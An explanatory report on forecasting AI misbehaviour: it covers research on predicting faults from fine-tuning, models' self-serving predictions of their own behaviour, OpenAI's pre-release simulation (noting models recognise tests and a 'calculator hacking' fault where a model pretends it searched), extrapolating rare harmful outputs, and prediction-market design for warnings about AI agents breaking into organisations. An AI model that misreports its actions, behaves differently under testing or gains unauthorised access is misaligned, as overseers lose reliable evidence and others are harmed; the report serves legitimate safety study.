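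The datasets also had only 1,000 examples each, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Large developers use much more data and other methods, such as rewarding a model for success. Three of the four signals are the same for every model, so the system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. It can't explain much about why one model would pick up a fault that another doesn't.

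### Asking the model

Another way to get a forecast is to ask the model how it would behave. When Chen and colleagues had models forecast the effects of their own training, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested a more favourable case, in which a model predicts what it already does.

The researchers measured 12 models on nine evaluations, each with many conditions. In one evaluation, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

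| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

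Models did no better when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Their answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. The researchers conclude that the answers mostly reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, plus a bias in the models' own favour. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for agents in general. Larger models showed no clear improvement. Extra training on a model's own record helped a little but also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict.

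If a model says that it wouldn't try to leave a test environment, that is therefore little reason for the colleague to lower the forecast. The measured behaviour of other models is a better guide, a kind of base rate. But somebody has to have run those models under the same conditions, so it can't be used for a completely new test. It also works badly where models differ a lot from one another. On one of two evaluations of agents that break policy, the correlation was −0.09. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't measure whether the rates are right, so even when the correlation is good, the forecaster still has to work out how common the behaviour is.

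### Simulating a release

A developer with a finished model can try it on realistic conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's researchers describe how they do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and remove details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after a user's message.
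3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
5. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast for each kind.
6. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between two models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The usual tests use prompts that have caused trouble before, so they are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

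The previous model's rate was harder to beat. The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, but the results didn't support this. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows before a release which kinds will change, so a developer can't choose the better method for each. The previous model's rate is still a good starting estimate, and the simulation is most useful as a reason to adjust it.

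The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, and traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering might remove much of the problem.

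Real conversations have another advantage, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time. An independent forecaster could use such public data to roughly estimate the rate of a common fault.

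Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and servers as they work, and an unreleased model acting on real systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 records of its staff's coding sessions. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge couldn't tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But all the accuracy figures above come from ChatGPT conversations, so they are weak evidence about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

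### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller sample in which nothing went wrong.

A prompt that produces a safe reply once may produce a harmful one if someone tries it often enough. Each prompt therefore has some probability p, however small, of producing the harmful behaviour. For a particular harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. For broader behaviour, they have to generate hundreds of replies to each prompt, which takes much more computing power.

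The largest values of p matter most, and these grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. To extrapolate, the researchers convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximum values) predicts roughly a straight line for the highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n and solve:

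ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1% have at least a one-in-100-million chance of producing the harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If this trend continues, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of prompts, n | Chance of a harmful reply from the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
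| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros. The developer has seen no harmful replies, but should expect one of its first 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful reply in about one of every ten attempts.

The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one of many prompts produces a harmful reply.

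They tested the method on several Claude 3 and 3.5 models, mostly using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000. One set of tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Another tested whether descriptions of jobs and personalities made a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a simpler log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest. An error of 1 in the table means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

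| What they forecast | Average error, extrapolation from the ten highest | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harmful instructions from the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk of harmful instructions, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of job descriptions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must have raised the average. The method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. A developer would usually rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it, although a forecaster who wants to be calibrated should correct for this bias.

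The advantage was smaller in some of the cases that matter most. When no job description in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast for the riskiest description was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler curve.

With only ten data points, one unusual prompt can tilt the whole line. The researchers tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They also assumed that later prompts would be similar to the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts once they learn what works, and people find new uses for a new model. The researchers suggest refitting the line with real prompts after release, so that the developer can see the risk growing before the first failure.

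## Scoring forecasts so that early correct warnings earn more

A developer that extrapolates from a small sample may conclude that a failure is several times more likely than other people think. Ordinary accuracy scores give a forecaster little reason to publish that conclusion, because on most questions the failure won't happen and the forecaster will score slightly worse than people who ignored the risk.

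### What accuracy scores reward

Metaculus' baseline score is a log score, rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and a correct forecast of 100% would earn 100. For a yes-or-no question Metaculus gives the formula as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ P)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On the question about unauthorized access before 2025, the crowd's 5% gave a 95% chance to the correct answer, so the formula gives 92.6. Metaculus lists the crowd's score as 93.0. The small difference probably comes from rounding and from movements in the forecast while the question was open.

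The score of 93 is less impressive than it looks, because with about three weeks to go almost anyone would have said "probably not". A forecast of 1% would have scored 98.6, and one of 30% would have scored 48.5. The crowd's peer score, which compares a forecast with other people's, was only 1.2.

The Brier score also gives too little credit for correcting forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance is 5% and everyone else says 1%. A forecaster who says 5% improves on their expected Brier score by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016, the same improvement as for correcting 50% to 54%. But a company might change its security plans on learning that a risk is five times larger than it thought, and would hardly react to the second correction.

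The log score separates the two cases better. Correcting a forecast from 1% to 5% improves the score by 0.041 on average, about 13 times as much as correcting one from 50% to 54%. Metaculus cites this sensitivity to very low and very high probabilities as a reason for using log scores.

### Paying for the improvement

A sponsor can instead pay for the difference between a forecaster's log score and that of the prevailing forecast. This is still a proper scoring rule, because the forecaster can't change the score of a forecast that someone else has already made. Copying the prevailing forecast earns zero, whatever happens.

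A forecaster who says 30% when the prevailing forecast is 5% earns ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, if the event happens. If it doesn't, they lose 0.31, because ln(0.70/0.95) is −0.31. Someone who waits until the prevailing forecast is 20% before saying 30% can earn only 0.41.

| Change in the forecast | Event happens | No event | Average if 30% is right | Average if 5% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | +1.79 | −0.31 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
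| 5% to 20% | +1.39 | −0.17 | +0.30 | −0.09 |
| 20% to 30% | +0.41 | −0.13 | +0.03 | −0.11 |

If 30% is right, the early forecaster's expected gain is over 11 times the late one's. But false alarms lower a forecaster's score. Someone who raises 20 forecasts from 5% to 30% when 5% was right will typically see one event happen, gain 1.79 units on it, lose 5.80 on the other 19 and end up about 4 units down. The rule also penalises a forecaster whose warning leads the developer to prevent the event.

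The payments in the second and third rows add up to those in the first. A sponsor therefore pays the same total whether one person moves the forecast from 5% to 30% or two people do it in stages, and the person who makes the larger correction gets most of the money.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turns this into a market where anyone may replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the score of their forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced. The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the first, however many people trade.

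This also prevents a simple fraud. If a sponsor measured improvement against an unpaid crowd of 14 people, a forecaster could ask some friends to enter 1% and then collect a larger reward for saying 30%. In Hanson's market, the group as a whole would gain nothing, because the friends would have to pay for moving the forecast the wrong way if the event happened.

In practice, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens, and a program sets the price. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the cost function for a yes-or-no question as

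C(q) = b ln(e^((q + a)/b) + 1)

Here q is the number of shares that traders hold in total, a sets the opening price, and b is the liquidity parameter. With a larger b, traders must buy more shares to move the price by the same amount, so they can win or lose more. A trader who buys x shares pays C(q + x) − C(q). The price of the next tiny fraction of a share is the market's probability:

price = e^((q + a)/b) / (e^((q + a)/b) + 1)

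Suppose the sponsor opens the market at 5%, which requires a = b ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94b. A forecaster who believes 30% then trades as follows:

1. They buy 2.10b shares, which raises the price from 5 cents to 30 cents.
2. They pay 0.31b for them, an average of 14.6 cents a share.
3. If the event happens, they collect 2.10b, a profit of 1.79b.
4. If it doesn't, the shares are worthless and they lose the 0.31b.

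These are the payments in the table multiplied by b. The average price matches the log score's break-even point between forecasts of 5% and 30%.

The sponsor can choose b so that the forecaster's expected profit covers the cost of their time. Ten hours at $50 an hour comes to $500, and the forecaster expects to earn 0.324b if 30% is right, so b should be 500/0.324, or about $1,540. The forecaster then pays $470 for 3,230 shares and profits by about $2,760 if the event happens.

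*LOPMM* (2026) shows that, for any opening price, the sponsor loses b × ln(final price/opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that happens. With b at $1,540 and the event's opening price at 5%, the sponsor loses the most if the event happens after traders have become certain of it. That loss is b × ln(1/0.05), or about $4,610. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor loses at most $79. A sponsor who believes the 5% opening price is accurate would therefore expect to lose at most about $306.

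Opening the market at 50% would reduce the sponsor's worst-case loss to b ln 2, about $1,070. But if everyone already put the probability at 5%, the first trader could expect to earn $762 by lowering the price from 50% to 5%, which would tell the sponsor nothing new. Hanson recommends opening the market at the sponsor's estimate.

A liquidity parameter, b, of $1,540 pays for the time of someone who already puts the probability at 30%, but it may not be enough to get anyone to investigate. Suppose a researcher starts at 5% and thinks ten hours of work has a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 30%, and will otherwise lower it to 2.2%. The work would earn them only 0.042b on average. To cover $500 for their time, b would have to be about $12,000, and the sponsor could lose up to $36,000 if the event happened. The sponsor would pay this researcher only $500 on average, but would need to have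 the larger sum available.

*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) compares Hanson's rule with a market maker based on logarithmic utility, with both set to the same worst-case loss. The logarithmic-utility market maker has less liquidity than Hanson's near 50% but more near 0% and 100%. It would probably pay more for the same correction on questions priced at 1% or 2%.

According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), honesty is the best strategy for a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade. But a trader who plans to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, hope that others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

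### Paying for lead time

The market rule rewards forecasters for moving before other people, but not for giving the developer more time to act. If the price is 5% until someone moves it to 30%, that person makes the same profit whether they trade in January or the day before the event. One remedy is to lower b over time. If b halved in July, a trade in January would pay twice as much as the same trade in December. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) shows that a market maker can gradually reduce its payments for information while keeping its original limit on losses.

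Metaculus rewards lead time by averaging scores over the planned lifetime of a question. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the time before someone's first forecast counts as zero. The peer score at any moment is

Peer score = 100 × (ln P − ln G)

where G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to what happened. If all the others say 5%, someone who says 30% gets +179 if the event happens and −31 if it doesn't, the same as under the market rule but multiplied by 100.

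Suppose a question is open for 100 days, everyone else stays at 5%, and the event happens on day 80. Someone who says 30% from day 10 has 70 days at +179 and a final score of 125. Someone who says it from day 70 gets 18. If the event never happens, the earlier forecaster loses more, 27.5 points instead of 9.2. (This assumes that both leave their forecasts at 30%, although they should usually lower them as the deadline approaches.)

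Metaculus also measures coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. Someone who first forecasts halfway through can have at most 50% coverage. When a tournament question hides the crowd's forecast at the start, Metaculus can make that period count for half or all of the coverage. This gives people a reason to forecast before they can copy the crowd.

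The drawback is that forecasters have to keep updating, which a researcher with one good hunch may not have time to do. Metaculus' spot scores avoid this by grading only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, usually when the crowd's forecast becomes visible. Metaculus has also considered ranking people by their forecasts 10% of the way through each question. This seems a good compromise for early warnings, because it leaves time for some research and gives no credit for late copying.

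Metaculus used to compare tournament forecasters with the crowd's median, which is closer to rewarding improvement on the prevailing forecast. Most people got negative scores because the median is hard to beat. Many found this demoralising, and some took part less. Peer scores average zero across all participants, so more people can do well, but copying the crowd usually earns a small positive score. A sponsor who wants only new information should accept that most participants will earn nothing.

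### Secrecy and false rumours

Under time-averaged peer scores, forecasters can lose points by explaining a warning. If the forecaster who said 30% on day 10 persuades everyone else to match that forecast by day 40, the advantage ends, and the forecaster's score if the event happens falls from 125 to 54. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who commented less after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". This is a serious problem for a developer, because the reason for a warning often shows what to fix.

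Under the market rule, a forecaster who has moved the price and holds the shares loses nothing by explaining why, and may even gain by selling early if others push the price higher. But the same incentive also rewards spreading false rumours. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious 2017 poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Nobody established that the poll's creators had bet on it, but someone who planted a false report of an AI break-in could make money the same way.

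Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for the accuracy of the group's forecast, so that sharing information raises their own reward. The sponsor must then base payments directly on the score instead of dividing a fixed prize, so it can't know the total cost in advance.

### Questions that close early only on Yes

A question about whether agents will break into another organisation this year can resolve Yes on any day, but No only at the end of the year. Averaging scores only over the days the question was open therefore rewards forecasters who exaggerate the probability at the start.

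Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the rule that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open used at the time. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. Suppose a forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, p determines the whole score. If it doesn't, p counts for only 2 of the 52 weeks. The expected Brier score is

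0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.74, so someone who believes 10% should report 74%. Sempere and Lawsen also found a question about Thailand's prime minister leaving office where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, though they doubt that people exaggerated deliberately. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its professional forecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

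The remedy is to divide the total score by the question's planned lifetime and count the days after an early resolution as zero. Both terms then carry the weight 2/52, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus does this, and gives the example of an employee, Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and a small chance of losing it at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast for the first week is 24%. Without the correction, the honest forecast averages 36 points and a forecast of 99% in the first week averages 68. With the correction, the honest forecast averages 56 points and the exaggerated one 48.

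A drawback of the correction is that correct warnings about imminent events earn little on long questions. Suppose a forecaster had given a break-in by an AI developer's agents a 30% chance on 1 July 2026, against a crowd at 5%, on a question open until 31 December. If the question had resolved Yes on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, the forecaster would have received credit for 20 of 184 days and a peer score of about 19. Shorter questions reduce this problem. On a question covering only July, with the crowd at 1% and the forecaster at 6%, the same 20 days would have earned 116 points.

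### Rewarding the work behind a forecast

Every proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but some give people more reason to do research first. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a model he developed with George Noarov and Matt Weinberg. An expert must forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Today they may flip the coin as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip. They start by considering every bias equally likely, so after k heads in n flips they believe the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In an AI laboratory, each flip could represent one more trial run of an agent.

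To compare the rules fairly, Neyman scales each one so that someone who says 50% without flipping gets 0 and someone who knows the bias exactly gets 1 on average. The expert keeps flipping until another flip would improve their expected score by less than it costs. When flips are cheap, they stop after about

n = √(p(1 − p) G″(p) / 2c)

flips. Here p is the true bias and G(p) is the expected score of someone who knows it. G″(p), the second derivative, measures how sharply the rule rewards small improvements near p. It is 5.18/(p(1 − p)) for the scaled log score and 24 for the scaled Brier score. With a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the formula gives these numbers of flips.

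| True chance | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161 | 173 |
| 5% | 161 | 75 |
| 2% | 161 | 48 |

Under the log score, the expert does the same amount of work whatever the event's true probability. Under the Brier score, the expert does slightly more work than that for an event with a 50% chance, but less than half as much for one with a 5% chance. This is a strong argument for the log score if the sponsor is worried about rare misbehaviour.

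The advantage is smaller on average across all biases. If the sponsor wants the smallest average error, the log score comes within about 3% of the best possible rule and the Brier score within about 10%. If the sponsor mainly wants to avoid very large errors, the Brier score does better than the log score.

In this model, precise forecasts are expensive. Halving the average error takes four times as many flips, and because the number of flips grows only with the square root of the payment, the sponsor must pay 16 times as much. A sponsor with a limited budget may learn more by paying for rough estimates on many questions.

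The coin model assumes the expert starts with no idea of the answer, whereas early warnings start from a prevailing forecast, such as 5%. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a sponsor who knows the starting forecast and limits payments to a fixed range. The rule that best rewards learning is then V-shaped, with its lowest expected payment at the starting forecast. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) explains that under such a rule, forecasters in effect report only whether their estimate is higher or lower than the starting forecast, and that the rule pays most for a surprising answer that proves correct.

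The V-shaped rule motivates research but doesn't distinguish an estimate of 6% from one of 60%. The sponsor could add a small log-score payment to get forecasters' exact estimates as well. The sponsor also has to know what forecasters might learn. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that when sponsors know this only roughly and want to do well in the worst case, the log and Brier scores are each the best choice in some situations.

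### When forecasters can't pay for losses

All the relative payments above require forecasters to lose money when they are wrong. If a sponsor can't collect those losses, the market rule rewards false alarms. With b at $1,540, someone who agrees with the market's 5% could move the price to 99.9%, win about $4,610 if the event happens and pay nothing if it doesn't. This earns $231 on average for a forecast that the person doesn't believe.

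*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) lists ensuring that people can cover their bets as one of the problems a designer has to solve. Slides by Hanson (2016) give a simple rule: traders can change the forecast only if their balance would stay at zero or above under every outcome. Under this rule, a researcher with $470 could move the price from 5% to 30%, but one with $100 would have to stop at 11%.

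Caution can have a similar effect even when people can afford the loss. Suppose someone has $1,000 in total and would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved it. If they put the probability at 30%, they would move the price only to about 13%, because going further would put too much of their money at risk. A reader who saw 13% would underestimate their concern.

A sponsor can reduce this problem by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), such rules don't require forecasters to be neutral about risk, but they do require the prize to be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. An employee whose company shares would fall after a break-in might value the money more if one happened, and so exaggerate its likelihood. A sponsor that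 knows how cautious forecasters are can instead adjust the payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that any rule for such forecasters has a version that makes honest reporting their best choice and gives them the same incentive to gather information.

Another option is to pay only rewards and never charge for mistakes. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) finds that a kinked rule, like the V-shaped one, is again the best choice when losses are impossible and rewards have no upper limit. For the researcher who was considering ten hours of work, the sponsor could offer:

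- $19,000 if they say "higher than 5%" and the event happens
- $1,000 if they say "lower than 5%" and it doesn't
- nothing otherwise

Someone who does no research expects $950 from either answer. The researcher expects 0.1 × 0.3 × $19,000 from the warnings and 0.9 × 0.978 × $1,000 from the reassurances, a total of $1,450. The extra $500 covers the cost of the research. But the sponsor pays an average of $1,450 to get it, and would pay an average of $950 to someone who guessed, so it should make this offer only to a few people who are likely to do the work.

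Metaculus tournaments don't charge forecasters for losses either. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and those with a negative total get nothing. In a tournament with a single question, someone who agreed with the crowd's forecast of 5% would earn nothing by forecasting 5%, but would have a 5% chance of a prize by forecasting 30%. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because a forecaster who exaggerates on all of them will probably finish with a negative total. Contests that pay only the top few places create a stronger incentive to gamble.

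## Choosing a platform, a prize or a bounty

A researcher who gives a 30% chance that an AI developer's agents will break into another organisation this year has to decide where to record that forecast. The options differ in who can see the forecast, who decides whether it came true, and whether the researcher can earn a reward for it.

| Place | Cost to enter | Who sees it | Who resolves it | What it pays | How it can fail |
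|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatebook, a website for personal predictions | Free | The author and anyone they choose | The author | Nothing | The author can judge their own forecasts generously |
| Published hash | Free | Nobody, until the author opens the file | Anyone who reads the opened file | Nothing | The author can seal many files and open only the right one |
| Metaculus | Free, but staff must accept a new question | The public | Metaculus staff | Usually nothing, with cash in some tournaments | Few people forecast AI misbehaviour |
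| Manifold | Free, with play money | The public | Usually the question's author | Play money | Loose criteria, and traders with inside knowledge |
| Real-money exchange | The forecaster's stake | The public sees the price | The exchange's own procedure | $1 for each winning share | No contract on the question, or few people to trade with |
| Company's internal market | Staff time | Employees | The company | Small prizes | Managers can ignore or hide the price |
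| Commissioned panel | Paid by the client | The client, and others if it publishes | The organiser | Fees, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy | The client chooses the questions |

A private record made the same day is a good first step for almost anyone, because it takes a minute and establishes the date of the warning. It becomes better evidence if the author shares it with a colleague who might disagree. Someone who wants a developer to act should also post the question publicly or tell the developer, who won't see a private record.

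A developer that wants forecasts about its own unreleased model has a harder choice, because the public can't see the evidence. An internal market uses what employees know without disclosing it outside the company. But employees may hesitate to bet against a project that their manager runs, and the company might not want a record showing that its staff had given a break-in a 40% chance. An outside panel under a confidentiality agreement avoids the problem of employees' hesitation. A panel of 15 people, each working ten hours at $50 an hour, costs $7,500 plus the organiser's time.

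### Real-money exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known exchanges, let people bet real money on events. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi) puts trading on the two at tens of billions of dollars a month. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening could make a large profit by buying shares at 5 cents that pay $1 if it does, but only if the exchange lists the question and somebody is willing to sell at that price.

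Long deadlines can also make it misleading to read a share's price as a probability. At 4% interest, a dollar that arrives at the start of 2033 is worth about 79 cents at the start of 2027. Traders who were 95% sure that an AI system would gain unauthorized access to a computer before 2033 would therefore pay only about 75 cents for a share, unless the exchange paid interest on their stakes.

US rules were still changing at the end of 2026. In March, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, asked for comments on topics that included inside information. It described prediction markets in that notice as "information aggregation vehicles" (Federal Register, 2026). On 23 November, the CFTC published a final rule on the data that exchanges must report, which will take effect in stages (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*,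 2026). The proposed version covered each customer's occupation and employer, which the CFTC considered particularly important for detecting insider trading (Seward & Kissel, *CFTC publishes notice of proposed rulemaking for prediction markets*).

By the same day, the CFTC had also sent the White House a final rule on its oversight of prediction markets (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). That rule could affect which contracts exchanges may offer. US law already lets the CFTC block contracts that involve unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and a contract on an AI break-in might qualify. On 3 December the CFTC proposed further rules on marketing and incentive programmes (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*). These may affect sponsors who want to pay people to trade on neglected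 questions. For now, researchers can't count on finding a real-money contract about how AI agents will behave.

### How contests distort forecasts

The free platforms attract people with points, rankings and prizes, which can reward something other than an honest forecast. The scoring rule that Sempere and Lawsen found at Good Judgment Open is an extreme case, because someone who believed 10% could do best by reporting 74%. If an event had a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards, the best first-day report would be even further off, at 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but they seem to have entered 1% as 1 in the formula.) Good Judgment told them that it had pointed out the flaw during the government-funded tournament where its team became known, and that the other participants had voted not to correct it.

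Rankings by average Brier score also discourage people from forecasting uncertain events, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.04. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, so it worsens the average either way. Someone who cares about the ranking does better to skip the question, although a 30% forecast may be what a developer needs to hear. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median wherever a person hasn't forecast. Skipping a question would then score the same as agreeing with the crowd, so someone who thought the crowd was wrong would have a reason to say so.

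Competition discourages explanation too. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus' ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on a median of only 9% of the questions they forecast, although one commented on 60%. Some people may simply dislike writing comments. After few people took part in the first round of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress, its organisers required at least three comments from each participant, but participants could still withhold their best information.

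Prizes for the top places distort forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 30% chance, and the best score on this question wins $1,000, with ties splitting the money. If everyone reports 30%, each person gets $100. If one person reports 99% while the others still report 30%, that person wins the whole prize if the event happens, for an expected $300. Reporting 1% instead wins the prize if the event doesn't happen, for an expected $700.

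The others can exaggerate as well. If the site accepts forecasts from 1% to 99%, and three people report 99% while seven report 1%, each again expects $100 and nobody can gain by changing their forecast. The average report is 30.4%, close to what they all believe, but the median is 1% and a reader learns nothing from any single report.

Asking more questions reduces the incentive to distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. By forecasting honestly, the forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by luck alone. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised the figure to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting any one forecast helped much less.

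Metaculus now shares its prize money more widely, and it handles early resolution in a way that avoids the flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule. Before entering a contest on another site, it is worth checking how that site divides prizes and handles early resolution. People still have an incentive to withhold information wherever they compete on relative scores.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

A contest can have a single prize and still reward honesty if a better score only raises the chance of winning. Jens Witkowski and co-authors worked out a lottery of this kind. For n forecasters and one question, each person's chance of winning is

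1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1, and they can raise the second term only by improving their own score. If all ten forecasters report 30%, each has a 10% chance. Someone who reports 99% instead has a 14.9% chance if the event happens and a 1.1% chance if it doesn't. If the event has a 30% probability, that averages 5.2%, about half the chance they would have by reporting honestly. For contests with many questions, the researchers hold one such lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters consider the questions independent.

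The lottery gives people little reason to do research. If nine people say 5% and a tenth correctly says 30%, the tenth person's chance of winning rises only from 10% to about 10.6%. With a $1,000 prize, the early warning adds about $6 to that person's expected winnings. Sempere and Lawsen warn that a steeper reward would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. A lottery therefore suits a sponsor who wants honest forecasts from people who already know something, while Hanson's market is a better way to pay for new research.

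### The market that gave away a secret

The people arranging an event often know the most about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May someone who knew of the plan opened a Manifold market on whether a well-recognised statement about AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders soon pushed the probability from 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the statement began betting that it would appear.

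The Center feared that a leak would spoil the launch, so it privately asked the market's creator to delete the market. The creator sold their shares and asked Manifold to remove it, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. The creator also hid some comments and changed their username, which made other traders more suspicious.

Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares without revealing how sure they were. Others flooded the comments with jokes. The price settled near 50%. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but the day before publication still gave the event only a 55% chance, and lost play money. The price reached 92% on 30 May, when a signatory saw the statement go online and bought shares, about 24 minutes before the Center announced it on Twitter.

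Outsiders did learn from the market, where the price rose sharply from 10% to 50%. But several traders knew the release date, and the price never came close to reflecting that because they profited by hiding what they knew. A question about a break-in could likewise trade at 50% while some traders already know the answer.

### Rules for employees in 2026

People who trade on confidential information in real-money markets can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired an employee who, it said, had used its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired, says the company bars staff from using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets".

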